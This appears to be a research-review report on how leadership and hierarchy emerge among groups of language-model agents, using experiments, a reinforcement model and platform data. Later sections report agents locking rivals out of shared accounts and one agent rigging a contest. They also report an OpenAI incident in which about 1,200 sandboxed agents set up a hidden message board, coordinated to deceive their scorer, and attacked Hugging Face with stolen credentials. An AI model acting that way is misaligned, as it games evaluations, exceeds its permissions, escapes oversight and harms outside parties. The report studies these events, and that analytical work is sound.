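In one run, 20 agents had to find the largest number, and they sent nearly all their messages to Agent 0. This does not look much like status, because the agents were copies of one model with the same prompt, apart from their agent numbers and data. If they all look for an agent to collect the results, the lowest-numbered one is the obvious choice, and another agent with that number would probably have become the hub instead. Some prompts also included hints such as "consider establishing a coordinator". No prompt appointed a coordinator, but these runs fall short of the strict case in which designers give no cues.

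Liu and colleagues conclude that leaders hurt performance on the hardest tasks because one agent has to process too much data. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because group size may explain part of the gap between runs with and without leaders. In groups of 50 or 100, even the best model never solved one of the hardest tasks. If leaders were more common in large groups, runs with leaders would look worse even if the leaders did no harm.

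The type of channel may matter too. When agents broadcast every message to the whole group, they all receive about the same number of messages, so hardly any could count as leaders by this measure. Going by the percentages, about a quarter of the hardest runs succeeded, but the best model's average on those tasks was 11.7%, so the percentages probably come from a selection of runs.

### Specialised roles without lasting ranks

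Agents can divide up work without producing a leader. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) ran about 25,000 tasks with eight models and groups of 4 to 256 agents. In the most successful arrangement, the agents worked in a fixed order. Each one read what its predecessors had finished, then chose its own role or sat the task out. With 16 agents, this arrangement scored 0.875 on a quality scale from 0.25 to 1, against 0.767 when Agent 0 assigned the roles. Another language model scored the results, and all the tasks were synthetic.

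The agents specialised, but they generally took a new role for each task, and groups of eight used 5,006 different role names in total. These short-lived roles are evidence against a status hierarchy, because rank has to carry over from one task to the next.

Dochkina nevertheless reports "spontaneous hierarchy formation", based on hierarchy depth, the length of the longest chain of agents that depend on one another. Depth rose from 1.0 in groups of four to 2.0 in groups of 64, and from 1.22 on the simplest tasks to 1.56 on the hardest. In another set of experiments, however, it stayed at 1.0 for every group size. More importantly, an agent that builds on another's work does not necessarily defer to it. A fixed working order also determines in advance whose work an agent can build on. When Dochkina removed the hub from groups of 32, quality recovered within one iteration, so these groups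 did not depend heavily on any particular member.

In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, El Kandoussi (2026) compared how agents behave in conversation by having different models discuss a fictional project in a group chat, such as a food-delivery app with a budget of €50,000. The prompt gave each agent only its own nickname and those of the others. Two other models then labelled 13,786 messages from 208 runs, including runs with other set-ups. They labelled a message LEAD if it assigned a task to another named agent.

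Some models earned this label significantly more often than others. Agents in mixed groups behaved less alike than agents in groups of identical copies, with an average similarity of 0.56 against 0.85, where 1 means the same mix of behaviours. Anthropic also saw copies behave alike when 18 of 30 agents on one model independently chose the same name for a branch of shared code. Mixed groups may therefore produce leaders more easily, although agent 2 and its four teammates were all copies of one model.

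El Kandoussi also ran the models alone, and LEAD messages disappeared. This was almost guaranteed, because an agent on its own has nobody to assign a task to. The result is therefore weak evidence for El Kandoussi's interpretation that the behaviour comes from interaction.

The experiment with real model names is more informative, because names such as "GPT-OSS 120B" and "GPT-OSS 20B" reveal a model's maker and size and could easily act as status cues. Yet LEAD messages became less common when agents saw these names, and no single model became dominant. The LEAD label also records only attempts to lead. The projects were fictional, so a model that handed out tasks might have had no followers.

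### Turnover on Moltbook

With larger populations, researchers can test whether the same agents stay on top. Two papers from February 2026 studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and reached nearly opposite conclusions. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) reports that influence concentrates on agents that provide useful technical services, which creates a "rigid hierarchy".

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found no stable hierarchy. Its researchers mapped who commented on whose posts each day, and the best-connected agents changed quickly. The researchers also posted questions asking which users were influential. The agents did not agree, and some referred to things that did not exist.

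Both papers could be right about what they measured, because attention can be very unequal every day and still go to different agents each time. But the turnover and the lack of agreement are fairly strong evidence that Moltbook had no status hierarchy at that point.

### Appointed and self-appointed leaders

Anthropic tested whether appointing a leader helps agents work together by having swarms of 10 to 80 spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. One prompt told the agents to form teams, another specified which kinds of team to form, and a third named one agent as CEO and told the rest to take assignments from it. The choice of prompt "did not make much difference", and the games were bad in every version.

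This test is limited because every game was bad, so their quality is weak evidence about the value of a CEO. Anthropic also averaged its published measures of coordination over the three prompts, and did not report how often the agents did what the CEO assigned. The result gives no reason to think the swarms badly needed a leader, but it doesn't show whether they would have followed one.

Wang and colleagues found that teams performed worse with appointed managers. On the contamination task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while the average team with a forum scored 76.5. The managed workers could communicate only with their manager, though, so their teams may have scored lower because workers couldn't communicate with each other.

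Some agents take over by force, which gives them dominance without status. In another Anthropic experiment, three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and at first did not know about each other. In many runs, one copy won by locking the others out of their accounts. Results varied widely between models, and 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In several of those runs, the agents held a contest between their versions, and the losers gave up the codebase.

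Anecdotes about agents that take charge are harder to weigh. One comes from the AI Village, a long-running project. Its agents have a shared goal, their own computers and a group chat, according to Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. Shaastra's *How AI agents societies evolve* reports that while 15 agents there were testing a video game, one running on a DeepSeek model appointed itself taskmaster and demanded status updates every 30 seconds. This was certainly an attempt to lead, but Shaastra does not report whether the other 14 went along with it.

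A Reddit post from June 2026 described four models that formed a pecking order. According to a repost, the agents started out with personalities and roles, so the order may have come from the set-up. A later summary adds that the agents resisted reassignment, which the repost does not mention. The original prompts and transcript could show how much of the ranking was already in the instructions. Even without assigned roles, a clear order could arise by chance among only four agents.

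### Imitation or interaction

Researchers also disagree about what produces such patterns when they do appear. Models may be imitating the bosses and subordinates in their training text, or the patterns may arise from the agents' interactions. The debate has mostly been about shared conventions. In one experiment, groups of models settled on common names for things. In *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help*, Quadir presented this result as a sign that agents "do not just follow scripts or repeat patterns".

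Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected in a 2025 paper that such behaviours are "observationally equivalent to data leakage", meaning that the results could look the same if the models had met the pattern in training. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, who ran the experiment, accept that such contamination is an important problem but maintain that it does not explain their main findings.

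The two explanations are compatible. Training enables a language model to write a sentence like "agent 3, take the next step", but the sentence has no effect without other agents. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* attributes behaviour on Moltbook to both training data and feedback from interaction. Some kinds of rank may not require human text, since the agents in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) learn from rewards. But dominance is different from status, so this does not show where deference among language models comes from.

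What determines which agent leads is easier to test, but the evidence so far is mixed. A shared habit of choosing the lowest number probably explains Agent 0's position in Silo-Bench. In El Kandoussi's mixed groups, differences between models explain, at least in part, which agents handed out tasks. Both explanations fit Agent 2's rise less well. It ran on the same model as its teammates and had neither the lowest nor the highest number, so events during the run probably mattered. Barkett, by contrast, found a ranking between copies only when the prompt specified one, but each pair had only one exchange in which to form one.

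An experiment could separate these explanations by starting many groups of identical copies from the same point, with neutral names and no mention of leaders or coordinators in the prompt. It would need several comparisons:

- **Repeated runs with shuffled names.** If the agent with a particular name usually leads, the name is the cause. If a clear leader emerges in most runs but under a different name each time, events during the run decide who it is.
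- **Swapped authorship.** Halfway through, the forum software exchanges the names on two agents' new posts in a random half of the groups. Teammates that keep following the name are deferring to the agent, while teammates that follow the content are responding to the plan.
- **A recorded discussion.** Some agents read the log of another group, in which nothing they write gets a reply. If they defer as much as agents in a live group, reading a familiar kind of conversation is enough to cause deference.
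- **Messages without prose.** Agents exchange only settings and scores. If a ranking still forms, it does not depend on imitating how managers write.

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) offers a statistical tool for part of this work. Riedl had agents play a guessing game without direct communication and tested whether their combined past behaviour helped predict what came next in a way that no single agent's behaviour did. Randomised changes to the set-up and comparisons with uncoordinated agents helped rule out patterns that only look like coordination. Assigning personas produced stable differences between the agents, so an experiment on spontaneous leadership would have to leave personas out.

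If agents follow an unwanted leader because of its name or number, a supervisor may be able to stop them by changing the labels. That probably won't work if they follow it because of what happened earlier in the run.

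## How does a small early advantage become a lasting rank?

An agent's small early advantage can become a lasting rank if being consulted once makes it more likely to be consulted again. This could explain how four coding agents come to follow a fifth, agent 2, whose plan is no better than theirs. One of the four happens to ask agent 2 for help and records the answer in the shared notes, where the next agent that needs help finds agent 2's name. Whether a leader emerges depends on how strongly agents favour whoever the others have already consulted. An agent can also take rank by force, without this gradual build-up.

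### A model of reinforcement

Suppose a team can ask four equally able agents, A, B, C and D, for advice. Let nᵢ be the number of times the team has consulted agent i, with every count starting at 1 so that each agent has a chance. The probability that the team consults agent i next is

P(i) = nᵢ^γ / (n_A^γ + n_B^γ + n_C^γ + n_D^γ)

The exponent γ sets how much past consultations matter. If γ is 0, history has no effect and each agent always has a 25% chance of being consulted.

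The first choice is random because all four counts are equal. If it falls on A, A's count rises to 2. With γ = 1, A's chance of the next consultation is then 2/(2 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 40%, and each of the others has 20%. With γ = 2, A's chance is 4/(4 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 57%. The table shows a lucky streak for A. These numbers are illustrative, not measurements of real agents.

| γ | A's chance after one consultation | After two in a row | After three in a row | Long run |
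|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% | 37% | 40% | Each agent's share approaches 25% |
| 1 | 40% | 50% | 57% | Shares settle at random values |
| 2 | 57% | 75% | 84% | One agent gets nearly everything |

When γ is below 1, a lead helps, but too little to sustain itself. With γ = 0.5, an agent with four times as many consultations as another is only twice as likely to get the next one, so the shares even out.

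When γ equals 1, an agent's chance of getting the next consultation equals its current share, so its share has no tendency to rise or fall. Shares swing widely at first and then settle, because the 1,000th consultation can change a share by only about 0.1 percentage points. Averaged over many groups, the four agents, ranked from most to least consulted, end up with about 52%, 27%, 15% and 6% of the consultations, even though they are equally able. If the same group started again, a different agent would probably lead.

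When γ is above 1, the leader's chance of getting the next consultation is higher than its share, so its share tends to grow. Eventually, one agent gets every further consultation. With γ = 2, the first agent consulted has about a 19% chance of getting every later consultation too.

*Avoiding defeat in a balls-in-bins process with feedback* (Oliveira and Spencer, 2018) uses a method that explains why the change comes at γ = 1. Applied to agents, the method gives each one its own alarm clock, which rings after a random wait. The wait averages 1/n^γ for an agent with n consultations so far. The agent whose clock rings first gets the next consultation, which gives exactly the probabilities in the formula. The average time an agent needs to collect infinitely many consultations is 1 + 1/2^γ + 1/3^γ + …, which is finite only when γ is above 1. In that case, one agent gets through infinitely many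 consultations while the others are still waiting for their next.

The clocks also give a threshold at γ = 1/2. If γ is between 1/2 and 1, the shares even out, but one agent eventually takes first place and keeps it. *Fixation of leadership in non-Markovian growth processes* (2024) proves this for any number of competitors. A group can therefore have a permanent leader with a barely larger share of consultations than anyone else, so researchers who report a stable rank order should also report the shares.

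A longer history makes a lead harder to reverse. With two agents and γ above 1/2, Oliveira and Spencer prove that the trailing agent's chance of ending up in the lead falls exponentially with the number of past consultations. At γ = 1, an agent with 4 consultations to its rival's 6 still has a 25% chance of ending up ahead. At 40 to 60, the chance is about 2%, and at 400 to 600 it is less than one in a billion. For γ above 1, *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* (Oliveira, 2018) shows that an agent with more than half of a large number of consultations will very probably never lose much of its share. A supervisor who hopes chance will displace a bad leader therefore has much better odds early in a run.

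The model does not include the quality of advice. Real agents can notice that an answer was wrong and ask another agent, which would weaken the feedback loop.

### How strongly language models follow earlier choices

Researchers first looked for this feedback in simulated social networks. De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia (2023), in *Emergence of Scale-Free Networks in Social Interactions among Large Language Models*, added agents running on GPT-3.5-turbo to a network one at a time. Each newcomer saw each existing member's random three-character name and number of friends, then chose whom to connect with. A handful of agents got nearly all the links, as the model predicts for γ above 1.

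GPT-3.5-turbo preferred certain letter combinations, so members' names as well as their popularity affected which ones newcomers picked. When the researchers shuffled the names before every choice, newcomers picked members roughly in proportion to their number of friends, which corresponds to γ = 1. Network scientists call this tendency to link to well-connected members preferential attachment. When the researchers also hid the friend counts, the choices looked random.

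*Homophily-induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-based Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) found that another model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, responded to popularity more strongly and came closer to simply choosing the most connected members. In both experiments, though, the models had little information besides the number of links. Agents that can read a colleague's code have other reasons to prefer one colleague over another.

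In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) adapted a well-known experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs. Each agent saw 48 song titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. In some groups, agents could see how many recommendations each song already had. For each of 13 models, the researchers ran eight such groups with the titles in random order and eight with the most popular songs at the top. They also ran one large group per model without the counts, to learn how appealing the songs were on their own.

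Seeing the counts made the same songs succeed in one group and fail in another. The first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the songs' own appeal did for 12 of the 13 models, and for all 13 when songs were listed by popularity. In the original experiment with people, the rankings moved towards the songs' own appeal over time in 15 of 16 groups. With the models, the average change was close to zero when popular songs were listed first.

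More capable models were less susceptible to herding, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when popular songs came first. Current agents are therefore probably less susceptible than most of the models in this experiment, at least for choices this simple. The comparison with people is loose, since they listened to songs while the models read lyrics. The experiment ranked songs rather than agents, but it isolates the feedback well because the agents influenced later choices only through the counts.

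Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, looked for the same feedback in groups of up to 512 identical agents working on tasks such as coding and planning. They applied the formula above to claims, the intermediate results that agents produce and build on. Agents were more likely to build on claims that had already attracted activity, and this effect was stronger in larger groups. In the largest groups, the most active tenth of agents made about 34% of the contributions.

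These results fit the model, but there are other explanations. Some claims, such as a result that ten other steps depend on, matter more to a task and would attract activity even if agents ignored each other's choices. In some groups, the communication structure also placed one agent at the centre, which gave it an advantage from the start. The measure also counts who did the work, so an agent may score highly without influencing the others.

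### Weaker models in central positions

In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) let agents decide how closely to work with each other while they answered questions together or held debates. Each network contained two types of agent, which differed in their underlying model, their role or both. Zhang and Krishnamurthy modelled each network as one-way links from agents that supply information to those that receive it. Each link has three weights: message length, the number of extra rounds of communication and the amount of reasoning devoted to the communication.

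A network starts with four unconnected agents and grows over 100 steps:

1. Software proposes pairs of agents, often including a newcomer. It favours the type that has communicated more so far, but always gives the other type some chance.
2. The agent supplying information writes a message to persuade the other to connect.
3. The receiving agent decides how much weight to give the link.
4. The software scales the new weights so that every step adds the same total, and then updates the network.

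The researchers measured a type's influence by dividing the communication it sent by the communication it received. When the two types ran on a stronger and a weaker model from the same family, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, the type on the stronger model usually gained more influence.

An agent's role could outweigh the strength of its model. "Explainers" had more influence than "verifiers", and "proponents" more than "opponents", even when the verifiers and opponents ran on a stronger Gemini model. Zhang and Krishnamurthy call this a glass-ceiling effect, after the barriers that keep qualified people out of senior positions. Over five further rounds of communication, false claims spread in networks where influence did not match reliability, while correct answers spread where it did.

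A weak model can hold a central position, but these experiments don't show that early luck can put it there. The software favoured the more prominent type, so part of the preferential attachment was built in. Within each type, the software chose agents at random, so an agent's early success did not get it proposed more often than others of its type. Zhang and Krishnamurthy also prove that, under their assumptions, each type's share of communication approaches the same value wherever it starts, whereas in the simple model with γ = 1 the final shares depend on early luck. The lasting differences in their networks must therefore come from a steady preference for one type.

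That preference may have little to do with status. Explainers supply information and verifiers check it, so explainers would tend to score higher on a measure that divides communication sent by communication received. The prompts also assigned the roles, so this hierarchy is not strictly spontaneous.

### Attention on agent-only platforms

Social platforms for AI agents have much larger populations than any of these experiments. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed 7 million posts by 32,000 agents on Chirper.ai, a platform similar to X, from April 2023 to May 2024. A few agents had far more followers than the rest, much as on human platforms, and about 43% of the follow links were mutual. But unusually many agents had between 10 and 25 connections. Researchers had linked this kind of irregularity to automated accounts on human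 platforms.

Chirper's software may have steered some of this attention. According to *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026), the platform had a recommendation system and kept brief notes on whether an agent's past encounters with another had gone well. These notes could help a good first impression last.

Upvotes on Moltbook were extremely concentrated from the start. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) studied the platform's first 12 days, during which 15,083 accounts posted or commented. The top 1% of accounts received 97% of the upvotes. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one account has everything, was 0.601 for posts but 0.992 for upvotes.

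Accounts that posted early received far more upvotes. The first quarter of accounts to post averaged 1,692 upvotes each, and the last quarter averaged 1.9. A few extreme values raise the first average, but the medians also differed, at 21 and 1. Price and colleagues do not treat this as proof of feedback. Early accounts had more time to collect votes, faced less competition and may have had more skilled operators or promotion from the platform. Nobody could reliably tell which accounts humans were running. One post received 886,840 upvotes, so many votes must have come from accounts that wrote nothing in that period or from repeat voting.

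Other measures show less concentration. *MoltGraph* (2026) found that the top 1% of agents accounted for 29% of engagement over 30 days. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that the top 10% received nearly half of all incoming interactions. Upvotes are easy to give and probably exaggerate how much influence the top accounts had.

*Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) found only a weak correlation (0.25) between agents' posts and followers, but a strong one between followers and karma, a score based on other agents' approval. The paper concludes that agents sought out peers with a record of reliable contributions. That may be true, but popular agents would gain both karma and followers simply because more agents saw them.

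Few agents stayed long enough to keep a rank. Price and colleagues observed a median of 2.48 minutes between an account's first and last activity, and *Form Without Function* (2026) found that 92.7% of sufficiently active agents had stopped within a 40-day window. This helps explain why *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* found very unequal activity but no lasting authority. Reinforcement is much more likely in a work team that keeps the same members for 12 hours.

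### Rank taken by force

An agent that controls access can put itself on top in a single step, without building up any influence first. In Anthropic's August 2026 experiment, the three agents rewriting one program in different languages had incompatible instructions for a single server, so only one could succeed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours for each model it tested and sorted them into four outcomes:

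- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent stopped taking part.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict.
- **Unsettled:** the conflict was still going on at the end.

Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or remained unsettled. Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce 98% of the time, but in some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent first locked the others out and later reversed this as part of a truce. Anthropic found that greater capability did not reliably make agents more cooperative, and that capable agents could use force faster.

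In many of the truces, the agents explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. This is good for supervisors because it returns the decision to the people who gave the conflicting instructions.

A truce can also leave out the agents' users. In one case, Mythos 5 agents settled a dispute by holding a contest between their versions. The contest was not entirely neutral, because the agent using Rust looked for criteria that would seem fair but favour its own version. The agents accepted the result peacefully, but two of the three users did not get the outcome they had asked for, and nobody had consulted them.

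Anthropic created the conflict deliberately, after seeing similar behaviour in real use, so the percentages do not measure how often agents take control by force in ordinary work. Each agent also needed the server to finish its task, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the agents wanted rank for its own sake.

### What would weaken each kind of feedback

Restarting the agents removes any preferences that have built up in their contexts. But in the song experiment, every agent was new and made only one set of choices, and the agents still followed the crowd because the counts recorded earlier choices. If a supervisor restarts a coding team but leaves its notes and forum in place, the same agent may therefore rise again.

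Hiding the counts in the song experiment removed the agents' shared history, and separate samples of agents then produced nearly the same rankings. In the 2023 network experiment, the researchers also had to shuffle the names. A coding team could similarly remove the authors' names from its notes, although a detailed plan might still attract followers because of its content.

Hiding history is a disadvantage when the leading agent is better. Zhang and Krishnamurthy tested a related measure by reducing the weight of links from explainers to verifiers. Answers became modestly more truthful when the explainers were less reliable, but less truthful when they were more reliable. A supervisor therefore needs an independent way to check which agents are right before reducing differences in rank.

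**Rotating partners.** No experiment described here tested rotation directly, but the four-agent model allows a rough estimate of its effect. Suppose software assigns a fifth of all consultations in rotation and the agents choose the rest. With γ = 1, the effect of early luck eventually disappears, but slowly. If one agent is well ahead after 100 consultations, its lead over an equal share halves only by about the 3,200th. With γ = 2, the leader still ends up with about 84% of consultations, and the software would have to assign somewhat more than half of them to equalize the shares. These figures are also illustrative, but they suggest that occasional rotation does little to offset strong feedback.

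Giving every agent the same budget and tools, and no notes from an earlier run, removes some sources of advantage. It does not stop reinforcement, which in the model produces a leader among four identical agents. It also does not prevent force if every agent can lock the others out. In Anthropic's experiment, lockouts would have been impossible if no agent had been able to change another's access, but the three agents would still have had incompatible instructions.

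## How did OpenAI's agents organise themselves in July 2026?

OpenAI's agents organised themselves into several large projects with changing coordinators, and no agent directed the whole group. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found each other on a message board. They worked together to deceive their automated scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The best-known coordinator sent about 10% of the assignments while it was active.

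The most detailed account comes from Wijk and colleagues at METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. They spent six days at OpenAI with a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning. This was too much to read in that time, so they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis and spot-checked its work by hand.

GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes that the investigators overlooked for some time. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and the investigators warn that it may have exaggerated how well those agents coordinated. It ran one search specifically for team structures, but the investigators had little time to read the results. Their figures on who directed whom are therefore rough and may make the group look more orderly than it was.

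### An unplanned message board

On 7 July, OpenAI restarted a set of tests called ExploitGym, which measure whether a model can take advantage of security flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox with its own task and budget. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass and noticed traces of one another in a store of software packages they all used. They had different tasks, but a general way to fool the scorer would help all of them, so they had a strong reason to cooperate.

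Late on 8 July, an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 asked for help by creating a folder in the store with its message as the folder's name. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and within six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Some of this growth happened because OpenAI launched more sets of agents on 10 and 11 July, and many of them found the board.

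PHASEONE10841 does not seem to have realised that it had started anything. It apparently believed the others had discovered messaging independently, and it did not know that some agents had set up a smaller board a few hours earlier.

The agents soon developed shared habits, often without anyone in charge. One was the mailbox, a folder where others could leave messages for a particular agent. The first clear case, on 9 July, received no messages. About five hours later, another agent created a mailbox because the main list had become too crowded, apparently without knowing about the first. A third agent's mailbox followed, and within about seven minutes a fourth agent had inspected and copied it. By the end of 13 July, mailboxes held more than 19,000 messages. The idea spread because it was useful, and the investigators do not report that any coordinator promoted it.

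### The handover to PHASEONE[big]

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent introduced itself to PHASEONE10841 as PHASEONE[big], where "[big]" replaces text that OpenAI redacted. It had the same task but a much larger remaining budget, and it asked for the older agent's notes. PHASEONE10841 reasoned that the new agent "can take over research" and sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects.

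PHASEONE[big] therefore began with advantages. It had the notes of the agent that had been on the board longest, and those notes fitted its task exactly. It could also keep working while many other agents ran out of budget. Luck probably mattered less here than in the simple model of reinforcement. The similar name may also have helped other agents recognise it, although nobody has tested this.

PHASEONE[big] then began to divide up work. By about 13:00 on 9 July, it had sent 31 assignments, and it eventually sent hundreds. Some early ones read like requests. In one, it listed the parts of a job it was taking and suggested parts for the other agent. It reasoned that the group could form a broad coalition but was duplicating too much effort.

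PHASEONE[big] also revived projects that others had dropped. An agent called 49903 had proposed an experiment to learn how the scorer worked, and several agents near the end of their budgets tried it on the morning of 9 July. Interest then faded. PHASEONE[big] read the reports, put a series of agents in charge of the idea and told them to recruit volunteers that had little budget left. Early on 11 July, they found a promising recruit. A dozen or more agents offered to help, and the recruit produced a partial result.

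PHASEONE[big]'s appointments did not always work out. It put an agent called US58 in charge of finding out why the agents' working environments sometimes reset, but US58 made little progress. An agent called NEWSIG later built a working system for monitoring the resets. The investigators do not report anyone assigning NEWSIG the job.

Wijk and colleagues summarise PHASEONE[big]'s role by saying that it orchestrated a significant fraction of the research into cheating. Two of their estimates help to show how large that fraction was:

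- **Share of assignments.** PHASEONE[big] sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods. Its share was about 20% on 9 July and about 5% by 11 July. The estimates combine two different ways of recognising an assignment, so they are uncertain.
- **Reach.** Of 30 agents that the investigators sampled at random, 9 had at some point received work that came from PHASEONE[big], either directly or through agents that passed parts of their own assignments on. With such a small sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

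PHASEONE[big] sent about one in ten of the assignments on the board. An equal share among several hundred agents would be well under 1%, so it was far more active than a typical member. By comparison, agent 2 in the groundwater experiment gave more than half of its small team's instructions. Strong reinforcement would have made PHASEONE[big]'s share grow over time, but it shrank, partly because PHASEONE[big] became less active while new coordinators became busier.

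Neither estimate shows how much the other agents deferred to PHASEONE[big], because the investigators did not test whether agents would have accepted the same requests from an unknown agent.

### Agents trained to delegate

The coordinators were emergent leaders, but the agents had already learned in training to hand out and accept work. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. It also trains its leading models to communicate through an official tool that lets one agent start a few subagents and delegate tasks to them.

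OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the unauthorised communication to this training. On this account, models learned that working with other agents helps and began doing so through unapproved channels. OpenAI found rare cases of this during training, and the more serious kinds, such as sharing data with other agents, became more common over the course of one training run.

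The same training may explain why agents accepted assignments from strangers. A researcher suggested this to Wijk and colleagues, but investigating it was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI. If so, agents without such training might form a similar board but be much less willing to take orders on it. The incident is not enough to settle this, because nearly all the agents involved ran on one model.

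### Other coordinators led the attack

The attack on Hugging Face was the group's largest project, and PHASEONE[big] did not lead it. On 9 July, PHASEONE10841 suggested looking for a way into Hugging Face. The next day, an agent called 38148c found working login credentials and shared them. Early on 11 July, it found a way to get data out of the company's servers. Once another agent had confirmed the method, hundreds of agents dropped other projects to use it.

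That afternoon, an agent called JAN183411 made the next breakthrough and quickly became an important coordinator. It and other agents, including one called LILY, assigned agents to separate "lanes" of work. GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis identified eleven main coordinators of the attack. PHASEONE[big] also assigned some work, mainly to find out whether the attack could help with its own project. It seemed to lose interest when the agents it had assigned found nothing.

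JAN183411's rise suggests that a useful discovery could bring an agent influence, perhaps by drawing attention to it, but the agent also has to start handing out work. 38148c's discoveries started the attack, yet the investigators do not name it as a coordinator. Similarly, in the groundwater experiment, agent 4 made the discovery but agent 2 took charge.

The agents that joined the attack mostly gave reasons of their own. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined between about 08:00 and 09:00 on 11 July, the busiest hour for joining. An agent could have several reasons:

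| Reason in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or reaching it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or other agents' work | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring because the chance was there | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

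Only 25 of the 100 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, so a superior's orders were probably not why most of them joined. However, the investigators did not check these labels closely, and an agent's reasoning may omit things that influenced the agent. The sample also comes from several hours before JAN183411's breakthrough, so it is better evidence of why agents joined than of how much direction they accepted after joining.

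Following the crowd probably mattered more than following a leader. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly took part. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, but noted that the task was impossible and that its peers were attacking, and decided to continue. Agents can conform to a group in this way without any ranking among its members.

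Agents also influenced one another by sharing code and techniques that worked. To measure influence, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol rate how much each message changed what its readers did. The highest-scoring post was a bundle of code. In another case, at least three agents seem to have worked out a technique before an agent called GSTX[big] did, but GSTX[big]'s version was the one that spread. It may have spread because it came with ready-to-use code, though the estimated times of discovery could also be wrong.

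Orders made up a fairly small part of the agents' messages. When the investigators sorted messages by their opening words, about one in 20 fell under coordination, which covered plans, holds and assignments. More than half shared information or ideas. The true share of coordination messages is probably somewhat higher, because some assignments began like ordinary replies.

### HOLD, VETO and owner

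The agents developed a small vocabulary for managing shared work. They used HOLD to ask others to wait, VETO to block a proposal, GO to let it proceed and STOP to end an activity. They called the agent responsible for a file or project its "owner". These words resemble the rules of an organisation, but nobody could enforce them, and agents only sometimes obeyed them.

They worked well in one case involving a shared file. Its owner, agent B, had stopped responding, and the file had disappeared. Agent D had a copy but hesitated to upload it, because the team had agreed that only one agent should write to that location. D looked up what another agent had done in a similar situation, announced a countdown and uploaded the copy when nobody objected. B later returned, thanked D for taking over and left the file alone.

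OpenAI also reports that when JAN183411 asked the "swarm" to hold while it prepared its next step, the others complied, and one agent reasoned that it needed to "respect JAN hold". This is one of the clearer signs of deference, because the agent named who had asked. The agent may still have waited for a practical reason, such as to avoid spoiling work that JAN183411 had started.

In other cases, the conventions failed:

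- One agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it and went ahead when none did.
- An agent found that somebody had changed its files although it had issued a HOLD.
- Another complained that a set of programs was blocking its work and that the agents running them had ignored its requests to pause.

An agent could also set aside its doubts when a peer posted GO. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped before running code on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had authorised it. Another agent posted GO with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Under OpenAI's order of authority, such a message has no authority. The sender did not need high status, because the first agent accepted the form of the message as permission.

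On 13 July, an agent realised that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. Anyone could post under any name, so agents began to add cryptographic signatures, which let readers check who had written a message. The agent CDA23, an important coordinator that day, announced that future GO messages would need a signature. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published the keys needed to check their signatures and had sent 429 signed messages.

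The signatures are good evidence that the sender's identity mattered to some agents. They do not show that those agents ranked one another, since a project owner's GO matters for that project whatever the owner's wider standing. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### A hierarchy or a tribe?

Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* described the agents as "organized into a sprawling hierarchy", in which PHASEONE[big] was the "new boss" that assigned jobs across the swarm. This description fits 9 July best, when PHASEONE[big] had just taken over the notes and sent about a fifth of the assignments. The work it assigned also passed down through several layers of agents, as in a company.

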